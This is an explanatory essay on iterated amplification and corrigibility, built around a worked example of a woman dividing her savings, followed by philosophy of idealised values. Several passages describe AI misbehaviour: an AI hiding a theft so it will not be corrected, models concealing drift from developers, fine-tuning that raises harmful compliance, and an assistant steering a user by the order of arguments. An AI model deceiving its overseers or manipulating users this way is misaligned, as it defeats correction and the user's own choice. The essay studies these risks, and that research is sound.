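Dai also doubted that anyone could separate helping a person from knowing their values. Suppose Ana asks her AI to make some money for the fund, and it hacks into a bank because it doesn't realise she would object. Christiano counted this honest misunderstanding as a failure of competence rather than corrigibility, and he expected a competent AI to avoid one this obvious. The AI would be incorrigible if it had hidden the theft because it knew that Ana would otherwise correct it.

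The distinction is reasonable, but it makes corrigibility a weaker guarantee than Ana might expect. Her assistant could ring her son to ask about his sister's debts, unaware that Ana would never have told him about them. It would hide nothing from Ana and would stop at once if she told it to, but her son would already know. To realise it should ask Ana first, the assistant would have to predict that she would mind, which in unfamiliar situations means predicting judgements she has not yet made. Even ordinary good help therefore requires some extrapolation of her values.

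Christiano answered that the first models don't have to be good at this. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that never works against the user and becomes better at modelling people as amplification proceeds, though he accepted that it could not reliably detect ambiguities at first. He called Dai's argument a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification might work. He added that even such a core would leave open whether people's values would drift while they deliberated.

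### The basin of attraction

These objections all describe ways errors can enter the chain. Christiano's main reason for optimism is that a corrigible AI would help remove them. In *Corrigibility* he argues that most agents want successors who share *their* preferences, so if an agent has a distorted version of Ana's values, the distortion will persist or get worse. A corrigible agent instead wants a successor that shares *Ana's* preferences, and even if it understands them poorly, it knows she would like the next model to understand them better.

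Christiano calls this a *basin of attraction*, a range of starting points that all lead to the same result. Developers would only have to get the first model close enough to right for it to help correct itself. He contrasts rounds that are like crossing a balance beam, where any step could end in a fall, with rounds that are like walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small stumbles don't change the direction of travel.

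A toy calculation shows how much depends on which picture is right. Suppose first that each round keeps 99% of whatever matters and nothing is ever repaired:

share left after n rounds = 0.99ⁿ

Now suppose that each round halves the existing error and adds one new percentage point:

e(n+1) = e(n)/2 + 1

Starting with no error, the two cases look like this:

| Rounds | Share left if each round loses 1% | Share left if each round also corrects |
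|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 95% | 98.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 61% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.0% |

In the second case the error settles at 2%, because halving 2% and adding 1 percentage point gives 2% again. The error approaches 2% from other starting points too. If the first model had an error of 10%, its successors would have errors of 6%, 4%, 3% and 2.5%.

Ana, for example, gives her own children a weight of three. If that weight shrinks by 1% a round, it falls below 2.1 after 36 rounds, though no single round changes it by more than about 0.03. The fund then scores more than the pensions, and £200,000 that Ana meant for her children goes to the fund. If the error instead settles at 2%, the weight never falls below 2.94 and the money stays in the pensions.

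Correction has to be strong enough, though. If each round removed a tenth of the existing error and added one percentage point, the error would settle at 10%. If each round removed only a hundredth, the error would climb towards 100%. Making the steps smaller doesn't automatically help. Each model may be better able to judge a successor that is only slightly more capable, but reaching the same capability will take more rounds.

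The error keeps halving only while the model stays inside the basin. Suppose a model stops helping Ana correct it once its error exceeds 20%. One bad round that adds 25 points would push the error past that limit and end the halving for good. Christiano allows for this when he says that amplification will manage its own drift unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility. He sees this as an advantage because researchers can look for a few distinct disasters instead of worrying about every slight change.

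Yudkowsky doubted that there was a basin for very capable minds. He compared deference to the belief that 51 is a prime number. Someone could perhaps design a brilliant mathematician who held this belief forever, but nearly everything else the mathematician learned would count against it. Similarly, an AI that thinks for itself may find less and less reason to defer to people who think differently. In his 2017 post, Christiano had already answered Yudkowsky's related worry that an AI might start to behave in extreme ways once it was intelligent enough to reconsider the principle behind its deference. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, rather than to be a separate principle it could examine and discard. He gave even odds that there was a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance.

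### Errors that nobody can see

The calculation assumes that each round halves *all* of the error. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) disputes this. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake soon reveal leaks and poor steering, but not how rusted bolts will behave in a storm, so the builders need a theory of storms and rust. Gillen thinks repeated testing will fix an AI's visible faults and then stop revealing problems to learn from, while the most dangerous ones remain.

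We can add his point to the toy calculation. Suppose that of the one percentage point of new error in each round, 0.9 is visible and 0.1 is hidden. Ana and her assistants halve the visible error every round, so it settles at 1.8%. The hidden error is only 1% after ten rounds, but it reaches 5% after fifty and keeps growing. For a long time, the chain would look as if its total error had settled.

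The corrigible AI could help look for hidden faults, but Gillen thinks it often can't see them any better than its developers can. A person may not discover that they disagree with one of their habits until they think carefully about it, and an AI may likewise not know that it will stop valuing deference after a year of reflection. Once it finds out, it may no longer want to tell the developers. Developers who see worrying signs can also train away the signs without removing the cause.

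A commenter under Gillen's post asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, when an AI has begun to notice a problem and still wants to tell someone. Another pointed out that people who lose their religion usually do so in stages, with plenty of doubts along the way. Gillen accepted that this sometimes happens and that a warning would then be useful, but he expected many of the changes to be too fast or too confused to catch. His conclusion that the method is nearly certain to fail depends on his estimates of how many hidden faults a future AI might have, which are hard for others to check. But his more modest claim, that correction works only on errors someone can detect, is hard to deny.

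### Evidence from repeated training

To tell whether an error settles or grows, researchers would need to run many rounds and put the same questions to every model. They should compare each model with the first one, as *SAHOO* (2026) does in its framework for AI systems that improve themselves, because comparing it only with its predecessor can hide a slow drift. In Ana's case, they would also have to compare each model's answers with what she says. They could plant a known fault in A(0) and see whether it shrinks, and they could give later models new abilities to see whether faults appear that the old tests missed.

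*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) is the clearest recent warning. In self-distillation, a model learns to answer as it would if given some extra text. The improved model then becomes the teacher for the next round. This has the same structure as IDA, with a short piece of text in place of Ana and her assistants.

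The researchers trained two openly available 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3, on 20 harmful requests that both models handled safely. The extra text was a single word, "Excellent". At first, the teacher's answers were just as safe with the word as without it. As training went on, Phi-4's rate of complying with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3's rose from 31% to 97%. Their performance on mathematics and on following instructions didn't suffer, so tests of their abilities alone would not have revealed the change.

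The statement "I like Owls" had a similar effect, while "Do not help with my request" left the models about as safe as before or safer. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the fixed text with a simulated user who accepted and praised refusals, Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. Larger Qwen3 models deteriorated more than smaller ones.

The researchers suspect that the extra text slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and that each round builds on the change made by the last. This resembles the uncorrected case in the toy calculation, though it happens much faster. Harmless questions chosen at random didn't produce the effect, but harmless questions that the researchers selected to produce it did. For each setting, they reported the version with the worst safety scores among those that still gave coherent answers, so the figures show how far the models can drift,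 not how far they typically do.

Nobody in this experiment tried to correct the models, so it doesn't refute Christiano, who expects trouble without correction. But it shows that a safe first model, safe training answers and a friendly user are not enough to keep the next models safe. Ana's habit of thanking her assistants might contribute to the problem.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) is more reassuring about repeated training. It reports that repeating finetuning mostly has no further effect. Some of the studies it reviews found that a model's existing biases grew when it trained on its own outputs, while others found that mixing in real data could prevent the loss of quality and variety that such training often causes. In IDA, new judgements from Ana would serve as the real data, which is a good reason to keep her in every round and not leave her work entirely to H′.

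*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the optimistic case. Under the theory's assumptions, when a model repeatedly trains on its own ratings of its answers, the influence of a flawed first model fades over the rounds, and fades faster if each round uses more examples. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar without retraining. Models repeatedly told to correct themselves within a single conversation improved for a while and then stopped changing.

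Neither result shows that the process settles near Ana's values. A model could lose every fault it started with and still end up counting her children one and a half times, if its own ratings favour that. The error in the toy calculation halves only because something in each round pulls the model towards her values, and in these studies no individual person does that.

Researchers have also made some progress on building corrigible goals directly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates. The AI predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent updates at no cost, then pursues that predicted reward without regard to later consequences, so it gains nothing by preventing updates. The method worked in simple simulated worlds and, as a prompt, with language models. This is evidence that an AI can have corrigible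 goals and still perform well, but the experiments didn't test whether those goals survive fifty rounds of distillation. The researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's *only* goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed up on this proposal.

If each new model also helps choose how its successor will learn, earlier guarantees may no longer apply. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that people must recheck them after every such revision, and lists as an open question whether they last through long sequences of updates. Until someone has measured this with a real person taking part, Ana has much better reason to trust three or four rounds, with her own checks after each, than fifty.

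## Does longer reflection lead to one answer, and should we follow it?

Suppose all of that goes well, and A(50) reports exactly what Ana would conclude after as much thought as she needs. Christiano's definitions assume that such a conclusion, J(q), exists for each question q. But her conclusion might depend on things that have nothing to do with q, such as which argument she heard first. Even if it didn't, she might have no good reason to adopt it.

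### The same two cases in a different order

Ana gives a benefit to her own child three times the weight of the same benefit to anyone else, but has never asked why. Her assistants put two cases to her. In the first, her daughter is in one burning room and two strangers are in another, and Ana can reach only one room. She would save her daughter. In the second, Ana sits on a panel that awards a single grant, and her daughter is competing with an applicant who needs it more. Ana thinks she would have to vote for the other applicant.

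If Ana hears about the fire first, she concludes that a parent may favor her own child. She then treats the panel as an exception and leaves the weight at three, because the panel's money, unlike her savings, isn't hers to give.

If she hears about the panel first, she concludes that the greater need should win, no matter whose child it is. The fire then looks like the exception, because nobody can compare needs in a burning house, while she has had months to think about her savings. So she lowers the weight she gives her own child to one.

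| Use of the money | Score if the fire comes first | Amount | Score if the panel comes first | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing her daughter's debts | 12 | £80,000 | 4 | £80,000 |
| Pensions for both children | 3 | £200,000 | 1 | £0 |
| The fund | 2.1 | £120,000 | 2.1 | £320,000 |
| Comforts for the children | 1.5 | £0 | 0.5 | £0 |

Both versions of Ana have considered the same cases and got no facts wrong. Each has a consistent view, with an explanation for the case that doesn't fit, and each would probably say that an odd example had misled the other. More time needn't bring them together, because each now judges new cases by the principle she has adopted. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sequences, then

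J(q, s₁) ≠ J(q, s₂)

and "Ana's considered judgement" doesn't pick out a single answer. This is *path dependence*. A tree of copies doesn't remove it. Separate copies could consider one case each, but the Ana at the top would still read one of their replies first.

### Order effects among professional philosophers

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether people trained in moral argument are better at resisting this. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The participants read about a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In *Switch*, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Push*, someone can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In *Drop*,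 a lever drops the victim onto the track. Everyone saw Switch and one of the other cases, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Participants who rated Switch and Push the same | 24% | 45% |
| Participants who rated Switch and Drop the same | 46% | 70% |
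| Professors specialising in ethics who rated their two cases the same | 26% | 56% |

People who had just condemned the push tended to think worse of the switch, but most people who began with the switch didn't go on to approve of the push. Philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on these problems and those who said they already had a stable opinion, shifted about as much as everyone else. The ethics professors shifted more than the other philosophers, whose figures were 42% and 52%, but the difference could be due to chance.

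Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Wording also affected answers, with 79% of philosophers choosing the riskier of two disaster programmes when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32% when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the findings about order.

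In Ana's example, the order changes both her verdict on a case and the principle she adopts. The evidence that order affects principles is weaker. In their first study (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. After seeing two pairs of cases in an order that encouraged such distinctions, 70% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% after the opposite order. But the later study, which used one pair of trolley cases, found almost no difference, with 59% endorsing it after one order and 62% after the other.

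A minute and a half is also much shorter than the reflection Christiano has in mind. The participants worked alone and never saw how they would have answered in the other order. Schwitzgebel has said he doesn't know whether telling philosophers about the effect would reduce it. It might make them try harder to be consistent, which could strengthen the effect. He added that even if their answers stopped changing, those answers might be wrong.

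Organised deliberation gives people more time and other people to argue with. The voters in America in One Room became slightly less hostile to the opposing party on average, but this doesn't show whether they would have reached different views if they had read their briefings in another order. A better test would randomly assign voters to one of two orders and question both groups again months later. If the gap between the groups had closed by then, longer reflection would have corrected for the order; otherwise, the order would have had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

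### The fully informed self

Philosophers had asked whether an idealised self could settle what is good for a person long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an actual person, A, and imagines giving A complete and vivid knowledge of their own psychology and circumstances, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve their ends. He calls the result A+. On his account,

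X is good for A if A+ would want A to want X, supposing A+ were to be in A's actual position.

A+ acts as an adviser here. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed the account this way to avoid a known mistake, overlooking that idealising a person can change what we want to find out. Fully informed Ana wouldn't pay anyone to research how often charitable funds fail, because she would already know, but that doesn't mean the real Ana shouldn't.

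Railton didn't expect the same life to suit everyone, and he thought we couldn't know in advance how many moral questions have determinate answers. If the order of the fire and the panel changes what A+ recommends, a follower of Railton could say that what is good for Ana is partly indeterminate.

Ana may also be unable to follow her adviser's reasons. Suppose A+ wants her to care deeply about people a century from now, for reasons that took A+ decades to understand. Ana could acquire this desire only by taking it on trust or by letting someone alter her, and it would be odd to call either an improvement in her judgement. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account can hardly achieve everything he wanted from it.

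Sobel (1994) calls the whole approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. To advise Ana on how to live, A+ has to compare the lives open to her, but some of what a life is like can be learned only by living it. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer gwern, distinguishes two kinds of agent that might make this comparison.

A *serial* agent lives one life after another and remembers them all. If she has lived as a gambler, she can't then find out what it is like to be a nun who has never seen a casino, because she still remembers the gambler's life. An *amnesia* agent forgets each life before she begins the next. When her memories return at the end, they include the nun's and the gambler's conflicting verdicts on both lives. She still needs a way to weigh those verdicts, which having all the information doesn't provide.

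Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. The traits that let someone appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another, so no single personality could appreciate them all. If someone did, she might be so unlike Ana that Ana would have little reason to care what she recommended.

gwern's main reply is that Sobel asks for a judge who never makes a mistake. Any moral theory would fail that test, since any agent might have to decide something that no computation can settle. If A+ may sometimes be wrong, she doesn't have to live every life. A commenter added that some comparisons are easy, since a day with a good book is obviously better than a day under attack from angry baboons. Another answered that it is obvious whether *some* computer programs will ever stop running, although Alan Turing proved that no method can tell us this for every program. A third suggested that if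 some well-informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, we should simply call the two lives incomparable.

Sobel's objection is only a limited problem for IDA in Ana's case, because she is dividing money, not ranking whole lives. But it does show that HCH leaves out firsthand experience, since a copy who exists for an hour can read about her daughter's life with £80,000 of debt but can't live any part of it.

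### Choosing among ideal selves

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, examined a view he had been inclined to accept, that something is valuable for a person *because* an idealised version of that person would value it. He compared people with a robot whose designers wrote "maximise paperclips" into its code. We could read the robot's goal and correct its mistakes about how to get paperclips. People have no such line of code, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles. Idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into consistent values, but different ways of idealising may produce different values.

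Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. It can't explain the appeal to him, but compares it to abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create either that world or one full of happy puppies. Perhaps the being has seen something precious that he can't see, or perhaps it has become alien to him.

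The facts alone don't pick out the right way to idealise someone. Both versions of Ana knew the facts about debts, pensions and funds, and still disagreed about how much her children should count. She can learn from the facts what each division would do, but not how to resolve a conflict between two things she cares about for their own sake.

Another approach is to use whatever method of reflection Ana favours now. But she may be as torn about methods as she is about money, or she may favour a bad one. Carlsmith points out that some people would choose a process that locked in their present beliefs before they had learned much. He also thinks a person could reasonably reject a process *because* it would make her give up something she cherishes. She couldn't do that if she always had to accept the result of the process she preferred.

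Before we can ask the idealised Ana which method to use, we have to know which idealised Ana to ask. The one who heard about the fire first and the one who heard about it later each approve of the principle that their order led them to, just as a successfully brainwashed person might approve of brainwashing.

Carlsmith also found no natural place to stop reflecting. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years define his values, it is hard to see why a hundred copies thinking for a billion years wouldn't define them better. HCH has the same problem, since its results depend on how long each copy can think and how many levels there are.

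Carlsmith concluded that people must choose which of their possible selves to listen to, and that these choices partly create their values. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend was not bound by such a self and could reject it.

The philosopher David Enoch raised a related puzzle in 2005, which a commenter quoted under gwern's summary. We check a watch's batteries because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, flat batteries wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Ana's reflective answer makes a division right for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct her mistakes before asking for it.

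The best reply is that Ana doesn't want to act on a false belief about her daughter's finances or on an old quarrel with her son, and that is reason enough to remove their influence. But this reply doesn't help her choose between the fire and the panel, because she has no preference about which she hears first.

### Eight ways to deliberate

Anyone who builds a system for extrapolating values has to settle on some actual form of deliberation. Issa Rice compared eight proposals. Some of the results were:

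| Way of deliberating | Does it resemble human thought? | Does the person take in results along the way? | Can the person understand the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People think for a very long time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated people do the same | Yes | Maybe | Yes |
| A machine predicts what people would say after more thought | No | Yes | Yes |
| Debate between AIs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Unclear | No | Yes |
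| Ambitious value learning | No | No | Maybe |
| IDA by imitation | No | No | No |
| IDA by reward | No | No | No |

Rice's "no" in the last column means that the person couldn't understand the outcome in the time available, though she might with unlimited time. IDA by imitation may not produce a stated conclusion. Ana could ask "What do I want?" and get an answer, but if she only asked for help with appointments and payments, her assistants would act on some view of her values without stating it.

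The proposals also differ in whether one person deliberates or many do, how quickly they must finish, and whether anyone may look at the outcome and veto it. Rice was still unsure which form Christiano had in mind. Rice also pointed out that the choice may not matter much if every serious proposal clears some quality threshold and leads to a good enough future, but it matters a great deal if better deliberation keeps leading to better futures.

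In reply, Wei Dai said he was "really worried" about how little anyone understands about how or why human deliberation leads to good outcomes in the long run. He thought a person deliberating alone would very probably get stuck or go badly wrong, and that groups often do too. Civilisation as a whole seems to make progress over very long periods, but he considered the process fragile, and nobody knows how to preserve it reliably or reproduce it in an artificial setting.

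This is a serious problem for HCH because every participant is Ana. In ordinary life, much of what corrects people's moral views comes from outside them. Ana's son may be furious, a friend may refuse to take her side, or she may see what happened to a family that did what she is planning. Copies of Ana can imagine these things, but only as Ana would. Her assistants could help by bringing in other people's arguments, but somebody would have to choose whose arguments to include.

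Another participant in the discussion disputed the assumption that a method gets better the more it resembles people sitting and thinking. People do predictably stupid things when they deliberate, and they are bad at judging situations unlike any they have met. A method might depart from human deliberation to get better results as well as to use fewer resources. That is possible, but to know that a change is an improvement, we need some idea of what good deliberation achieves, and Dai says we lack one.

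### First reactions to new questions

Armstrong suggested extrapolating much less. His *One-step hypothetical preferences* begins with the observation that people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about politics or music, but could give an opinion on either if a friend asked. Armstrong therefore imagines a large set of small interventions, such as a question, an email or something on television, each of which would prompt the person to compare two states of affairs. Each comparison gets a number, which is positive if she prefers the first state and larger if she minds more. Swapping the states changes the sign:

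P(x, y) = −P(y, x)

A *one-step hypothetical* is an intervention that presents a person with a question she has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a tribe of them alive today. Armstrong calls this a minimum extrapolation because it concerns what she would think on first meeting the problem, not what she would think if she were cleverer. An AI would have to estimate most of the answers, because nobody could ask her every question.

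He requires each intervention to be short and the first of its kind within a period such as a week, so that the AI reflects the person's values instead of changing them. This also deals with path dependence, because if one copy of Ana hears only about the fire and another only about the panel, each copy hears its case first.

The drawback is that the answers may conflict. One copy says her child comes first, the other says need comes first, and neither has tried to reconcile the two. Armstrong expects one-step hypotheticals to contradict each other more often than ordinary questions do, and he leaves resolving the contradictions to a later stage. He thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. If Ana favours her daughter whenever the money is her own and never when it belongs to others, the pattern suggests a principle that would explain both answers.

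One commenter doubted that even the change of sign would hold, since someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. Armstrong answered that such preferences depend on circumstances, which the comparison should include. Another commenter asked whether the questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up an answer, and Armstrong said "a bit of both".

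One-step hypotheticals can't replace reflection for Ana, because they would leave out whatever she could learn only by thinking for a long time, and somebody would still have to choose how to combine her first reactions. But they would give her a record of what she thought before any argument had changed her, which she could compare with the result of her longer reflection.

### Would other people arrive at the same view?

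If everyone who reflected well ended up with the same values, we would have less reason to worry about how they got there. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes an argument for this kind of convergence by the philosopher Michael Smith. He claims that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and that this is some evidence that rational and informed people would eventually agree.

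Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several reasons to doubt that longer reflection leads to one answer. Some past agreement came from pressure instead of argument. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president announced a revelation, but the US government had been pressing it to do so. We also judge past changes by the values those changes gave us, so naturally they seem like improvements.

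Much present agreement may also be shallow. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both pay for hospitals, because health is useful for either purpose. They would disagree much more if they could redesign human life.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will be close together, but that is little evidence of how close they will be after 100 miles. For example, if their directions differ by five degrees, they will be about 87 centimetres apart after ten metres and 14 kilometres after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back together, but shared facts and good arguments might bring people's moral views back together.

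Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect this pull to be strong enough. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, they argue, people may find the truth so alien that they won't want to act on it. If no such facts exist, different people have little reason to settle on exactly the same view. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these choices "free parameters". The method of reflection adds more, such as how much weight to give to intuitions relative to simple principles.

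They are concerned with humanity's whole future, where they think small moral differences could matter enormously. Ana needs agreement only among her own possible selves, about one sum of money. These selves share a past and a family, so they should agree more than strangers would. But her method of reflection also has free parameters, and the fire and the panel were enough to change the decision about £200,000.

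People might also ignore the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find their fully reflective selves undesirably alien, or would see no point in consulting them. In their example, you might believe that after countless years of ethical thought you would no longer favour your partner over a stranger, and still buy your partner a birthday present. An AI could try to explain the reasoning, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

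They think partial agreement combined with trade is more likely to lead to a very good future. For instance, people who want a pleasant, familiar world could have the Milky Way, while those who want as much wellbeing as possible could have the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The two versions of Ana can't bargain as easily, because they want the same £200,000 for different purposes.

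In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) recommends aiming for *viatopia*, his term for a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes without yet knowing what they are. In viatopia, catastrophes would be unlikely, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while most options were still open. Such a society could reflect for a long time without first committing to one method of reflection.

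### Extending concepts in human ways

Carlsmith has more recently considered what kind of reflection we should want from AI systems. People extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases by doing a kind of philosophy. They test a principle against their intuitions and revise one or the other to try to make them fit. AI systems will have to do something similar, because they will face many cases that nobody has thought about.

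He doubts that there is always one correct way to do it. For example, deciding whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments requires extending moral ideas that people formed mainly by dealing with each other. People could extend these ideas in several ways and still care which one an AI uses, because one of them is, in some sense, "ours". He therefore speaks of *human-like* philosophy instead of correct philosophy, and accepts that different humans may extend the same values differently. The question of whose version of philosophy an AI should use is then much like the older question of whose values it should serve.

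This is a reason to prefer IDA by imitation. The model learns from how Ana splits questions, notices exceptions and changes her mind, so it may learn some of her way of extending a concept as well as her conclusions. A model trained only on her final divisions of money would have to infer how she reached them.

Carlsmith doesn't think anyone needs to solve all of this before building advanced AI. He wants systems that follow instructions and don't try to seize power, and recognising the worst kinds of misbehaviour doesn't require sophisticated philosophy. An AI could have a slightly different concept of honesty from ours and still be honest in every case that matters. When a well-behaved AI is unsure how a concept applies, it can often ask.

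Manipulation is his main exception. People will soon depend on AI advisers that could manipulate them, often in situations they don't fully understand, so the advisers will need a concept of manipulation that people would endorse. Ana's two cases show how difficult this could be. An assistant that has learned which order leads to which division could decide the outcome by mentioning the panel first, without lying or hiding any facts. But it has to mention one of them first, so a rule against influencing her would forbid it to speak at all. A better rule might require it to tell her when it expects the order to matter and to show her where each order would have led.

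### Leaving the choice to Ana

That rule is also part of the best defence of IDA against path dependence. Ana's assistants are easy to copy, so they can run her reflection in both orders and show her the two tables side by side. She can then ask which principle she is more willing to live by, or whether some third principle explains both the fire and the panel. Nobody else has to decide which version of her is the authority. If she is still torn after seeing everything, she has learned something true about her values.

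A single real person can't do this, because once Ana has heard about the fire, she can't go back and hear about the panel first. The assistants could also try a hundred random sequences of arguments. If 95 of them led to a weight of about three, she could reasonably treat the other five as accidents. If the results split evenly, she should conclude that the question is open. But the count would depend on which arguments went into the sequences, so she should treat it as evidence rather than let the majority decide.

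Without extrapolation, Ana's answers would still depend on arbitrary influences. Her first answer, half and half, was the first split that came to mind. Her present values depend on the order in which she became a mother, quarrelled with her son and first heard of the fund. If an AI used the average judgement of many people instead, someone would have to choose the people and the questions. Every alternative needs a standard for what counts as a good answer, and most would give Ana less say in choosing that standard than extrapolation would.

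One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out, though, that someone with no firm opinion has little to lose by deferring to her future self, while someone with strong convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for to a process she barely understands. If Ana is certain that she must not leave her son with nothing, she doesn't have to accept the panel-first division just because some version of her would endorse it. She can treat that result as a reason to distrust the principle behind it, or set a minimum for each child before the reflection starts. She should set few such limits, because they might protect a prejudice.

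Carlsmith, too, thinks that a range of answers can be good enough. Even if his idealised selves disagree about a great deal, he expects hardly any of them to want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to spend his life that way. The two versions of Ana agree about more than that. Both clear her daughter's debts, give the fund at least £120,000 and spend nothing on comforts. That settles how to use half of her savings, as far as these two versions can settle it, and an AI could reasonably recommend those payments without knowing which order was better.

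The other £200,000 goes to the pensions on one path and to the fund on the other. Ana can think about it for longer, or have her AI hold the money while she does. If she has seen both paths and still finds neither more convincing, she can choose the pensions because she wants to be the kind of mother who would choose them. Her AI couldn't then argue against her by appealing to what she would choose if she were better informed, because the better-informed versions of her disagree.
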